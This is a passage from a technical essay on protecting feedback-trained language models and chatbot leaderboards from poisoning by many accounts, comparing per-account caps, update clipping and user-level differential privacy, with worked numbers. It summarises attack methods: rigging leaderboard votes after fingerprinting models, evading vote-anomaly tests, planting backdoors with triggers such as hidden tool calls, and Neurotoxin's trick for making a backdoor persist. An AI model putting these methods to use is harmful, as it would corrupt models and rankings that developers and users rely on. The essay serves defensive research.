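Most research on choosing a cap comes from differential privacy, because the more one person can contribute, the more noise the developer needs to hide it. In *Bounding User Contributions*, Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019) described a trade-off in which a low cap causes bias, because the remaining data no longer reflect what people did, and a high cap causes variance, because it requires more noise. For models that minimise their average error on the training data, they found that the best cap lies between these extremes and depends on measurable properties of the dataset. They also found that privacy adds some error that collecting more data cannot remove.

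Liu and colleagues give a rule for finding the cap in a simpler problem, which is counting how many items fall into each of d categories. Their estimate has two sources of error:

- Each item that the cap removes makes the total too low by one.
- The noise adds an average error of c/ε to each category, or d × c/ε in all, where ε is the privacy setting and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Raising the cap by one recovers one item from every user still above it and adds d/ε of noise error, so it reduces the total error as long as more than d/ε users are above the cap. The rule is therefore to rank users by contribution, from largest to smallest, and set the cap at the contribution of the user in position d/ε (rounded up). Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most twice the error of the best possible cap.

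Suppose the invented service wants to count its ratings by subject, with 2,000 subjects. At ε = 1, the rule sets the cap at the number of ratings given by the user in position 2,000, which is 200. No honest user loses any ratings, and an attacker with 250 poisoned samples needs two accounts. At ε = 0.1, the cap falls to 10, the number given by the user in position 20,000, and the attacker needs 25 accounts.

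If the service grows tenfold with the same mix of users, there are 100,000 heavy users, so the person in position 20,000 is one of them, and the best cap at ε = 0.1 rises from 10 to 200. The attacker again needs two accounts. As the service grows, a strict cap would waste the data of more heavy users, and the noise shrinks relative to the totals, so a developer who cares only about accuracy should loosen the cap. The noise itself offers some protection against poisoning, but a developer who copies the cap without the noise doesn't get it.

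Later work has improved on the simple cap without removing this conflict. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy*, replaced the fixed limit on samples with a smoother one to get better accuracy for the same privacy. Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, looked for the method of estimating an average that gives the smallest error on the worst possible dataset. The method they found keeps all of a heavy user's samples but squeezes their values towards the middle of the range.

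If ratings are 0 (thumbs-down) or 1 (thumbs-up) and the limit is equivalent to 10, a thumbs-down from a user with 200 ratings would count as 0.475 and a thumbs-up as 0.525. Switching all 200 ratings would change the total by at most 200 × 0.05 = 10. A user with ten ratings or fewer would keep the full range from 0 to 1. Rameshwar and Tandon set the limit in much the same way as Liu and colleagues, based on the privacy setting and the number of samples that heavy users contributed.

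None of these rules uses the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs or the price of an account, so the resulting cap can match a good defence only by luck. A developer who cares mainly about poisoning would first decide how many accounts an attacker should have to open, then set the cap to require that many. To make an attacker with N = 250 open at least 100 accounts, the cap has to be 2 or lower. A cap of 2 makes him open 125 and keeps 29% of the honest ratings in the invented population.

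Accuracy gives a developer who adds no noise even less reason to choose a strict cap, because a high cap doesn't require more noise in that case. The main argument for a low cap is then that heavy users are unrepresentative. Defence against poisoning would have to justify the rest of the accuracy lost to a strict cap.

### Vote limits on chatbot leaderboards

The closest measured case is chatbot leaderboards, where people have studied how many votes it takes to cheat. Chatbot Arena shows a user answers from two unnamed models, records which one the user prefers, and ranks the models from all the votes. It scores each model with the same formula that reward models use to score answers. An attacker who can vote repeatedly can push a favourite model up the ranking, much as repeated ratings could change a model in training.

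Huang and colleagues worked with the website's operators to simulate this attack using the real voting records. The attacker first has to work out which model wrote each answer. Simple statistics on word choice identified a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for that model whenever it appears and abstains otherwise. Moving a high-ranked model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The lowest-placed model they considered, which had far fewer honest votes, rose four places with 381.

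They write the cost of the attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the detector

where N is the number of actions, m is the most that one account may take, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The first term is the N/c calculation again, with a price attached. The detector, the program that recognises the models, cost at most $440. With no limit on votes, one account is enough and the detector is nearly the whole expense.

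Huang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of actions per account and suggest setting the limit at a quantile of honest use, such as the median. They did not test a particular limit. In the voting records, users cast 3.5 votes on average and everyone cast at least one, so the median cannot be above 6. With a limit of six votes per account, an attacker would need 522 accounts to lift the fifth-placed model to first.

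The attacker would need far more accounts if the limit applied to all interactions instead of only votes. His chosen model appears in only a small fraction of comparisons, so those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 interactions. At six interactions per account, he would need more than 34,000 accounts. Honest users also look at comparisons without voting, so a fair limit on interactions would be somewhat higher, but the attacker would still need many more accounts than under a limit on votes.

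Limits on interactions would help much less with feedback. By Hillel and colleagues' figures, an attacker needs about two prompts for each answer he wants to reward, so counting his prompts instead of his ratings toward the cap would roughly double the accounts he needs.

A more efficient attack also weakens the protection a cap gives on leaderboards. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker who votes only on their own model can need more than 10,000 interactions to raise it one place, and that daily limits per IP address could effectively prevent this. But the scores are connected, so a vote between two other models also shifts the target model's position. In their simulations, an attacker who identified every model and used every vote could improve a ranking with only hundreds of votes. With a cap of six votes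 per account, 600 votes would take 100 accounts.

Another defence is to flag accounts whose votes differ from the pattern expected of honest users. Huang and colleagues measured how many malicious votes an account could cast before such a test flagged it. The test works like a cap that applies only to suspicious accounts, so it has little effect on honest users. It caught an attacker who voted at random whenever his own model was absent, but not one who followed the public ranking on those votes, as most honest users roughly do. The operators could catch the second attacker too by publishing a slightly altered ranking, but larger alterations made the ranking less accurate for everybody.

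When Huang and colleagues wrote their paper, Chatbot Arena already used rate limits and bot detection and was adding logins. The website is now called Arena. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, does not specify how many votes each person may cast. Under the policy, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested how the size of a leaderboard affects the attack. They used about 100,000 public votes on 55 models and let the attacker add up to 10,000 more. The best strategy raised some models by as many as 20 places, while gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models rose most easily when several others had slightly higher scores, which may help explain why Min and colleagues needed so few votes in a larger dataset.

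Fleisig and colleagues also recommend that voters log in and verify themselves, so that an attacker has to coordinate many people. They would stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting, because an attacker can do this until his favourite appears. They did not measure how well either rule works.

They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. A leaderboard averages all the votes on a model, so honest votes offset false ones, but in poisoned training, honest ratings barely counteract a triggered backdoor.

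A cap therefore protects a large leaderboard much more than it protects a large company training on feedback. If 2,000 false votes among 100,000 are enough to move a model a few places, an attacker would need 100,000 among 5 million at the same proportion, although that is well beyond the sizes Fleisig and colleagues tested. With a cap of 10 per account, the attacker would need 200 accounts on the smaller leaderboard and 10,000 on the larger. A backdoor that takes 250 poisoned samples would need 25 accounts at either size.

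## What does clipping a user's effect on the model add to a cap?

A cap limits how many of a user's ratings count, but some ratings change a model much more than others. Ten ratings that contradict the model's existing preferences may change its parameters far more than ten that agree with them. Clipping limits how much a user's ratings can change the model, however many there are. Researchers developed per-user clipping for models that learn from data on people's phones.

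### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model while each person's data stays on their own device. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google uses it for its Gboard phone keyboard, and describes training as a series of rounds. In each round, the server picks some phones that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, and sends them the current model. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and returns only its update. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model.

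A round usually involves 50 to 5,000 phones from a population of a million to ten billion, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. Most phones therefore take part at most once. The server gets one update from each phone, however much its owner has typed, so the update is a convenient place to limit one person's influence.

### One round of clipped training

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, added clipping and noise to this averaging method. A round of their algorithm, DP-FedAvg, has five steps:

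1. The server picks each user at random with the same small probability, so that about m users take part.
2. Each user's device trains a copy of the model on all of that user's data. The difference between the trained copy and the original is the user's update, Δ.
3. If the update is longer than a fixed limit S, the device scales it down to length S.
4. The server adds the updates together, divides by m and applies the result to the model.
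5. If the developer wants a privacy guarantee, the server also adds random noise.

The formula for the third step is:

clipped update = Δ × min(1, S / ‖Δ‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters. With S = 10, an update of length 40 shrinks to a quarter of its size and keeps its direction, and an update of length 6 stays as it is.

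The server divides the sum of the updates by the expected number of users, m, even when a few more or fewer take part. One user's presence therefore can't change the weight of anyone else's update, and that user can move the model by at most S/m in one round.

In DP-FedAvg the learning rate applies inside the second step, before clipping, so it doesn't appear in this limit. Developers often use another learning rate, η, when they apply the average:

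new model = old model + η × (sum of clipped updates) / m

One user can then move the model by at most ηS/m in a round. DP-FedAvg is the case where η is 1.

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a small model that predicts the next word, using public Reddit posts by 763,430 users. Any limit S between 10 and 20 had little effect on how fast the model learned. They estimated that a private model, which also needs added noise, could match the ordinary model's 17.5% accuracy only with about 5,000 users in each round instead of 100, or roughly 60 times as much computation. A developer who clips without adding noise avoids most of that extra computation.

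### Ratings on a company's server

Chatbot users send ratings, not updates, so the company has to compute the updates itself. McMahan and colleagues point out that their method also works in a data centre. Their Reddit test was close to this case, because the posts were in one database and they grouped them by author. A company could group its ratings by account, pick m accounts for each round, train a copy of the model on each account's ratings with DPO or KTO, clip each update and average the results.

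An attacker who can only rate answers is weaker than one in federated learning, because he has to find ratings that produce the update he wants. In federated learning, an attacker who controls a phone can send any update he likes, and can skip the clipping unless the server checks.

But clipping requires more of the company than a cap does. The company must still use some label to link each account's ratings during training, and it must compute each account's update separately, whereas ordinary training processes a whole batch together.

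Clipping is less direct when the company trains a separate reward model. Users' ratings train only the reward model, so the company can clip each account's effect there. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores, which aren't tied to individual accounts. Limiting how far one account can move the reward model's parameters therefore doesn't give an equally simple limit on how far it can move the language model's.

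### What clipping adds

In ordinary training, an account's total push on the model is the sum of the pushes from its ratings. Suppose each rating pushes with length 1 and an attacker's 200 ratings all teach the same false claim, so their pushes point the same way and add up to 200. If clipping limits each account's total push to S = 5, his first five ratings reach the limit and the other 195 add nothing.

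An honest user's 200 ratings cover many subjects. If their pushes pointed in unrelated directions, they would add up to a length of only about 14, the square root of 200. Clipping would shrink this to 5, but all 200 ratings would still help set the direction, whereas a cap of five ratings would discard 195 of them. Clipping therefore lets a company learn from everything its most active users rate without giving them 200 times the influence of everyone else, though each of their ratings counts for less.

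Clipping also makes it harder for one account to spread its poison over many updates, which is a risk when a company only reduces the weight of a heavy user's ratings. DP-FedAvg puts all of an account's data into a single update, so in one pass over the accounts, an attacker's 200 ratings arrive in one round. Souly and colleagues found that concentrated poison needs more samples to work.

Clipping's other benefit is that it limits single ratings with an unusually strong effect. In DPO, the strength of the push from a comparison is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model assigns to the user's choice. If the model already gives that choice a 90% chance, the factor is 0.1. If it gives the choice a 10% chance, the factor is 0.9, nine times as large. Attackers want to change the model's preferences, so poisoned ratings usually contradict them and tend to have a strong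 effect. A cap counts each rating as one item however strong its effect is, whereas clipping also limits the size of that effect.

How much clipping helps depends on the limit S. McMahan and colleagues write that the ideal limit would be large enough to leave nearly all updates unclipped, because clipping distorts the average. A limit that high would let an attacker send updates as large as those of the most extreme honest users. A developer worried about poisoning would choose a lower limit, perhaps the length of a typical honest update.

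Once the clipping threshold S is so low that clipping shortens every update, halving S and doubling the learning rate η trains exactly the same model. Developers may well raise η this way if clipping has slowed training, so lowering S further may not help. The number to track is the product ηS.

### Many accounts within the limit

Clipping doesn't change an account's update if it is already within the limit. An attacker with 250 accounts can submit one poisoned rating from each, and every update may pass through unchanged. Like a cap, clipping can raise the number of accounts an attacker needs to one per poisoned sample, but no higher unless the limit is smaller than the update from a single rating.

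The attacker's accounts also have an advantage because their updates all point the same way. If 1,000 honest updates of length S pointed in unrelated directions, most of their effects would cancel out, and their average would have a length of only about 0.03S. About 32 poisoned updates of length S would contribute as much to the average. In practice, honest updates have a good deal in common, so their average is longer than this, but much of what they share concerns general qualities such as clarity. They may have very little in common on the obscure matter the attacker cares about.

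### Why more users need not shrink the attacker's effect

Suppose a company has n accounts, of which k belong to the attacker. It makes one pass over the data, so each account takes part in exactly one round, with m accounts per round. Each poisoned account moves the model by at most ηS/m. The largest combined movement occurs when they all push in the same direction, which gives:

direct movement from k poisoned accounts ≤ kηS/m

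The limit doesn't depend on the total number of accounts, n. With k = 250 and m = 1,000, it is 0.25ηS for a service of any size. New users make training longer, because the company needs more rounds to include them all, but they don't reduce the effect each poisoned account can have when its turn comes.

| Accounts (n) | Accounts per round (m) | Rounds in one pass | Most that 250 poisoned accounts can move the model | Most that all accounts together can move it |
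|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.25ηS | 1,000ηS |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.25ηS | 100,000ηS |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.0025ηS | 1,000ηS |

In the last row, the company instead uses its extra accounts to make each round larger. This lowers the attacker's limit, and he would need 25,000 accounts to get back to the original 0.25ηS.

With larger rounds, a single pass contains fewer updates, so the model may learn less from each honest user's account, though the loss could be small. McMahan and colleagues trained one model with about 100 users per round and another with about 1,250, for the same number of rounds, and the accuracy curves were almost identical. This suggests that a company with plenty of users could use large rounds with little effect on accuracy.

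The derivation matches the conditions of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. They trained Llama in batches of 32 and GPT-3.5-turbo one example at a time, in a single pass, and kept these settings as the dataset grew. They didn't clip anything, but each poisoned sample had the same share of one update at every dataset size, which may be why the number of poisoned samples needed hardly changed.

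The formula limits how far the parameters move, which is only a rough guide to the model's behaviour. In Souly and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed less than fivefold, whereas it would have risen 16-fold if distance were all that mattered.

The limit also grows with the number of passes through the data. If the company makes E passes, each account takes part E times and the limit becomes EkηS/m. McMahan and colleagues estimate that a private keyboard model would need 4,980 rounds of 5,000 users, so each of the 763,430 users would take part about 33 times. With S = 15, one user could move the model by 0.003 in one round and by about 0.1 over all of training.

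A company may instead train for a fixed number of rounds, T, however many accounts it has. An average account then takes part mT/n times, and the limit on the poisoned accounts' expected push is kηS × T/n, which shrinks as the service grows. Training on a random part of the feedback gives the same protection. Large federated systems already work this way. Avent and colleagues put the number of phones that help to train one model at between 100,000 and 10 million, even when the population is in the billions.

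### Where the limit breaks down

The formula applies when the developer adds the average update directly to the model. Most language model developers instead use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If honest data rarely affects a parameter, the divisor is small, and a small poisoned update can cause a large step. Each clipped update still has length at most S, but the model can move further than ηS/m. A developer can keep the limit by using the adaptive optimiser only while training each account's copy, before clipping, and then adding the plain average to the model.

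Another difficulty is that developers often raise the learning rate η when they use larger batches, to train in fewer steps without learning less. If both m and η grow a hundredfold, the attacker's limit, kηS/m, doesn't change. Some developers raise η only with the square root of the batch size, so η grows tenfold and the limit falls by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. Larger rounds are a full defence only if the developer doesn't raise η.

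The formula also counts only the direct effect of the poisoned updates. Honest accounts in later rounds compute their updates from a model that the poison has already changed, so those updates may differ from what they would have been. They may counteract the change, leave it alone or strengthen it.

### Do honest updates cancel poisoned ones?

One hypothesis is that clean gradients mostly don't cancel poisoned ones, because the two act on different parts of the model. A model with only two parameters shows why this might be true:

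output = a × task + b × trigger

The trigger value is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for b is multiplied by the trigger value, so it is zero on every clean example. Even a million clean examples would therefore change only a, leaving b to the poisoned examples. But a real network shares its parameters among many tasks, so clean data is bound to affect the backdoor at least slightly.

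Several experiments fit the hypothesis. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests on Pythia, each tenfold increase in clean training steps lowered the backdoor's success rate by roughly the same amount. *SilentCall* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B 161 times with different mixtures of clean data and examples that taught an AI agent to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success had no steady relationship with the poisoned share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a narrow range for ruling out dilution.

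Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect.

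Clarke and colleagues explain this with a model much like the one above. The task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, so the data cannot show which of them the behaviour depends on, and training tends to attribute it to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger separate the two, and training then attributes the behaviour to b instead. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clean data unrelated to the task weakened the backdoor, and for any particular attack, most honest chatbot ratings would probably be unrelated to the task.

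There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analysed a model that has already reached the best parameters for clean data. If poison pushes it a short distance d away, the clean data pulls it back with a strength of h × d, where h measures how sharply the clean error rises in that direction. Suppose a fraction ε of the data is poisoned and pushes with strength ε × g. The two forces balance when:

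d ≈ ε × g / h

If h is above zero in every direction, as the proof requires, the distance is proportional to the poisoned fraction, so more clean data protects the model. In the two-parameter model, changing b has no effect on clean examples, so h is zero and nothing reverses a shift in b. In their training runs, Halder and colleagues measured the model's general quality at higher poisoning rates than attackers usually need, and did not include backdoors.

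Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a simple classifier exactly to find how strong a trigger must be as the poisoned fraction shrinks. If clean data grows a hundredfold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, a linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, while a model that learns its own features needs one only about three times as strong. They offer this as an explanation for the near-constant numbers of poisoned samples that Souly and colleagues found, but in their own model dilution still helps the defender a little. They tested poisoned fractions of 1% or more, far above those in pretraining.

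Federated learning gives more direct evidence that honest updates can erase a backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (2022) presents an attack designed to prevent this. Most of the length of a typical gradient comes from a small number of parameters, so the attacker finds the ones that honest users change most and avoids changing them. The backdoor then lasts longer because honest updates rarely overwrite it. A chatbot user can't choose which parameters to change, but a backdoor with a rare trigger might happen to depend on ones that honest users' feedback rarely changes.

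A simple calculation shows how the evidence on both sides could be right. Suppose that each round of honest training undoes a small fraction r of the backdoor's push, and that the attacker's 250 accounts are spread evenly through training with m = 1,000. If r is zero, the final push is at most 0.25ηS, however many accounts there are in total. If r is 0.0001, it is at most 0.24ηS with a million accounts, 0.16ηS with 10 million and 0.025ηS with 100 million. The total number of accounts therefore seems to matter little at first, but honest users eventually dilute the attack nearly in proportion to their numbers.

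The turning point comes after about 1/r rounds, so experiments that stop well before then would show a fixed number even if dilution eventually works. For a rare trigger, r may be so close to zero that no real service reaches the turning point, but r is probably much larger for a false claim about a popular subject.

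## What does user-level differential privacy guarantee against a group of accounts?

Clipping limits how far each account can move the model's parameters, but not how much the model's answers change. If the developer also adds noise, they can prove a limit on how much the answers change. This guarantee holds against every attack, including unknown ones, but it weakens with each account the attacker adds.

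### The definition

Differentially private training is random, because the developer adds noise and often picks accounts at random too. Training twice on the same feedback gives two slightly different models, so any outcome, such as the model repeating a false claim about a company, has some probability. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the following holds for every outcome and for any two datasets that differ only in one person's data:

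P(outcome with that person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so one person can raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to at most 1.1%. At ε = 1 the maximum is 2.7%. At ε = 5, e^ε is 148, and the outcome could become almost certain. δ is a small extra probability, which researchers usually set below one divided by the number of people in the dataset. The calculations below omit δ unless otherwise stated, because it makes little difference to most of them.

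The same inequality applies to poisoning, where the user whose data might change the model is the attacker and the outcome is whatever the attacker wants the model to do.

Clipping without noise gives no such guarantee. If training involves no randomness, the same data always produces the same model, so every outcome has probability 0 or 1. Adding one account could change some outcome's probability from 0 to 1, and no finite ε allows that.

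The guarantee also covers anything computed from the trained model, as long as the computation doesn't go back to the users' data. A guarantee for a separate reward model therefore carries over to the language model trained against it, whereas a clipping limit doesn't carry over as simply. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use this property by applying differential privacy only while training the reward model and deriving the language model from the result. The company would lose the guarantee if it also used the attacker's prompts to train the language model.

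### Protecting one rating or one account

Differential privacy compares two datasets, which differ by one rating under the record-level definition and by everything one user submitted under the user-level definition. The same ε can therefore describe very different protection.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that most earlier work on private preference learning protected single ratings, although people usually give several. If one rating can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, then 200 ratings from the same person can multiply it by up to e^(200ε). A record-level ε of 0.1 becomes an ε of 20 for that person, which is practically no protection. A cap of ten ratings per account would reduce that ε to 1.

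Under user-level differential privacy, the limit on an attacker's influence depends only on how many accounts he uses. If he submits 250 poisoned samples from one account, the guarantee limits him as strictly as it limits someone who submitted a single rating, so he has to spread them over more accounts to weaken it. Under record-level privacy, spreading them out gains him nothing, because that guarantee depends on the number of samples.

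Zhang and colleagues also use a narrower guarantee that protects only the ratings. They assume that prompts and answers are public, which is reasonable when a company collects ratings on prompts it chose itself. But chatbot users write their own prompts and draw out the answers they want to reward. This guarantee limits the effect of their ratings, but not the effect of their text in the training data.

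### From one account to many

A platform sees Sybil accounts as separate users, so the developer needs to know what the guarantee for one user implies for k of them. Group privacy answers this by adding the accounts one at a time. The first account multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, the next multiplies the result by at most e^ε again, and so on. After k accounts the limit is:

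P(outcome with k accounts) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome without them) + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The last term is the sum of the δs, each multiplied by e^ε once for every step that follows it. Apart from that term, the guarantee for k accounts is the same as for one account at kε. The table gives the highest probability the guarantee allows for an outcome that would have a 1% probability without the attacker.

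| Poisoned accounts | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 250 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 12% |

An ε of 1 is usually a strong guarantee for a single user but useless against ten accounts. To stop 250 accounts from raising the probability much above 10%, the developer needs an ε of about 0.01.

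### The fewest accounts that could achieve a given result

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) turns this argument into a minimum size for a successful attack. In the paper, C measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For a backdoor that removes refusals, C could be the share of triggered requests that the model still refuses. Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimise J, the average of C over all the models that training might produce.

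The proof starts with a single account, with δ = 0 and a cost that is never negative. For any number a, "the cost is greater than a" is an outcome, so the definition applies to it:

P(C > a with clean data) ≤ e^ε × P(C > a with poisoned data)

The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of P(C > a) as a runs from zero upwards. If one curve is never more than e^ε times as high as the other, the same is true of the areas, so J(clean) ≤ e^ε × J(poisoned). Repeating this step for k accounts and rearranging gives:

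J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean)

To cut his average cost by a factor of τ, the attacker needs e^(−kε) to be no larger than 1/τ, which means:

k ≥ (1/ε) × ln τ, rounded up

For a tenfold cut, ln τ is 2.30, so the attacker needs at least three accounts at ε = 1 and at least 231 at ε = 0.01. Ma and colleagues counted training examples, but the bound applies to accounts when the guarantee is user-level. The formula does not include the number of honest users, though that number affects how small an ε the developer can practically use.

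Ma and colleagues also prove the corresponding limit on success. The attack success rate, averaged over training runs, cannot exceed e^(kε) times the rate without poisoning. Both limits apply at once, and which one is stricter depends on the starting rate. Raising the success rate from 1% to 90% means multiplying it by 90 and dividing the failure rate by 9.9. The limit on success is stricter in this case, so the attacker needs at least five accounts at ε = 1 or 450 at ε = 0.01.

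The starting rate matters a great deal for attacks by ordinary users. In Hillel and colleagues' two-option tests, it was 5% for belief in the fictional animal and 34% for agreement with the false financial news. At ten ratings per account, the 200 poisoned ratings about the animal would take 20 accounts, and the 100 about the news would take ten. With a user-level ε of 0.1 and the same starting rates, the guarantee would have limited belief in the animal to 37%, below the measured 65%. It would have limited agreement with the news to 76%, above the measured 73%.

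A positive δ weakens the guarantee in principle, because a finite number of accounts might then bring the attacker's cost to exactly zero, which is impossible when δ is zero. At ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a billion, for example, the formula no longer excludes a perfect attack once the attacker has about 185 accounts. With that many accounts, the factor e^(kε) alone already leaves the attacker nearly unrestricted, so δ changes little in practice.

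### A certificate for one answer

Sometimes a developer cares less about average success than about whether the model's answer to a particular question can change. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a result by more than a stated amount. Xie, Li and colleagues derived a certificate for models that choose between fixed options, such as yes or no, in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022).

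Let A be the option that the model favours and B the runner-up. F_A and F_B are the model's confidence in each, averaged over the models that training could produce. With δ near zero, k poisoned accounts can lower the confidence in A to no less than e^(−kε) × F_A, and raise the confidence in B to no more than e^(kε) × F_B. The answer can't change as long as the lower limit for A stays above the upper limit for B. This gives:

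k < (1 / 2ε) × ln(F_A / F_B)

If the model has 90% confidence in the right answer and 5% in the runner-up, the ratio is 18 and half its natural logarithm is 1.45. At ε = 1 the certificate therefore covers one account. To cover 250 accounts, ε must be below about 0.0058. If those confidences are 60% and 30%, the certificate covers no accounts at ε = 1 and only three at ε = 0.1. A model's confidence is probably lowest on obscure subjects, which may also be the easiest to poison.

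The attacker in this proof can change his data and model updates in any way he likes, although an honest server still clips the updates and adds the noise. Ordinary chatbot users have far less control, so the certificate also covers them.

A smaller ε doesn't always give a better certificate, because it requires more noise, which makes the model less confident and brings F_A and F_B closer together. Xie and colleagues found that the best ε was about 0.63 for telling handwritten zeros from ones, 0.15 for telling pictures of aeroplanes from birds, and 0.22 for judging whether tweets were positive or negative. With 200 users and an ε of 0.63, the digit model had 97% accuracy, and the certificate covered at most about four malicious users.

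The certificate couldn't have covered many more users, because δ was 0.0029. In the full formula, a δ that large limits the certificate to four users even if the model is perfectly confident. A company with millions of accounts could use a much smaller δ.

The certificate applies to an average over many possible models, and Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate that average. A company normally releases only one model. The group privacy limit is more useful in that case because it bounds the probability that training produces a model that misbehaves.

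### Whether a large user base rescues the guarantee

The ε that a company can achieve depends on how many accounts it has, so a very large service might be able to reach the tiny values needed to protect against a group of 250 accounts. Calculating the group guarantee with ε and δ alone understates the protection. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) offer a more exact method in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, which uses a single number, μ.

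Dong and colleagues compare detecting whether a person's data was in the training set with guessing whether a single number was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. Training has a guarantee of μ if detecting the person's data is at least as hard as guessing the curve. Dong and colleagues describe a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private.

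They also prove that a guarantee of μ for one user gives kμ for a group of k. For poisoning, this means that an outcome with probability p without the attacker can rise to at most:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ)

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of the area under the curve to its left, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. A probability of 1% corresponds to the position −2.33, so if kμ is 2.33, the position moves to 0 and the probability can rise to 50%.

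Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give an approximate formula for μ when a developer trains with clipping and noise:

μ ≈ (m/n) × √(T × (e^(1/z²) − 1))

As in the account of clipping, n is the number of accounts, m the average number in each round, and T the number of rounds. The noise multiplier, z, is the size of the noise that the developer adds to the sum of the updates, divided by the clipping limit S. The formula applies when accounts are added, which is what the attacker does, and when the developer selects each account at random in every round. In a single pass over the data T is n/m, so with z = 1 the formula becomes:

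μ ≈ 1.31 × √(m/n)

The next table uses this formula with 10,000 accounts in each round, and an outcome that has a 1% probability without the attacker.

| Accounts (n) | μ for one account | Highest probability with 25 poisoned accounts | Highest probability with 250 poisoned accounts | Poisoned accounts at which it can reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.041 | 10% | Almost 100% | 57 |
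| 100 million | 0.013 | 2.3% | 83% | 178 |
| 1 billion | 0.0041 | 1.3% | 10% | 562 |

A service with 100 million accounts has a good guarantee against 25 poisoned accounts and almost none against 250. These guarantees are estimates rather than certified limits, because small errors in the approximation may add up over a large group. The older method gives a weaker guarantee for the same training. A μ of 0.013 is equivalent to an ε of about 0.065 at a δ of one in a billion, and group privacy would then allow 25 accounts to raise the probability to 5%.

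User growth helps, but slowly. If the number of accounts grows a hundredfold, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned accounts, because new users add rounds and each round adds noise. With or without noise, k poisoned accounts can push the sum of the updates by at most kS. But random noise from T rounds accumulates in proportion to √T, so the attacker's push becomes harder to distinguish from the noise as T grows.

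The guarantee covers one training run. If the company updates the model 100 times and the same accounts take part each time, μ is ten times as large. For a service with 100 million accounts, 25 poisoned accounts could then raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to 83%, which would require 250 accounts in a single run. A company that updates its model every few hours would reach 100 updates within weeks.

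### More noise

A noise multiplier of 1 with 10,000 accounts per round adds little noise, and a developer could add more. Google trains Gboard's language models with differential privacy, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical setting of 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. That is about 11 times as much noise relative to the average update.

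Suppose a company used Gboard's setting for 3,000 rounds, selecting accounts at random from a pool of 100 million in each round. By Bu and colleagues' formula, μ would be about 0.0005, and 250 poisoned accounts could raise the probability of the 1% outcome to at most 1.4%. The attacker would need more than 4,500 accounts before the guarantee allowed a probability of 50%.

Part of this protection comes from using less of the feedback. Accounts can take part 19.5 million times in total during the run, which averages about 0.2 times per account. The rest comes from the noise. If the noise multiplier were 1 and the rounds stayed the same, 250 accounts could raise the probability to 12%.

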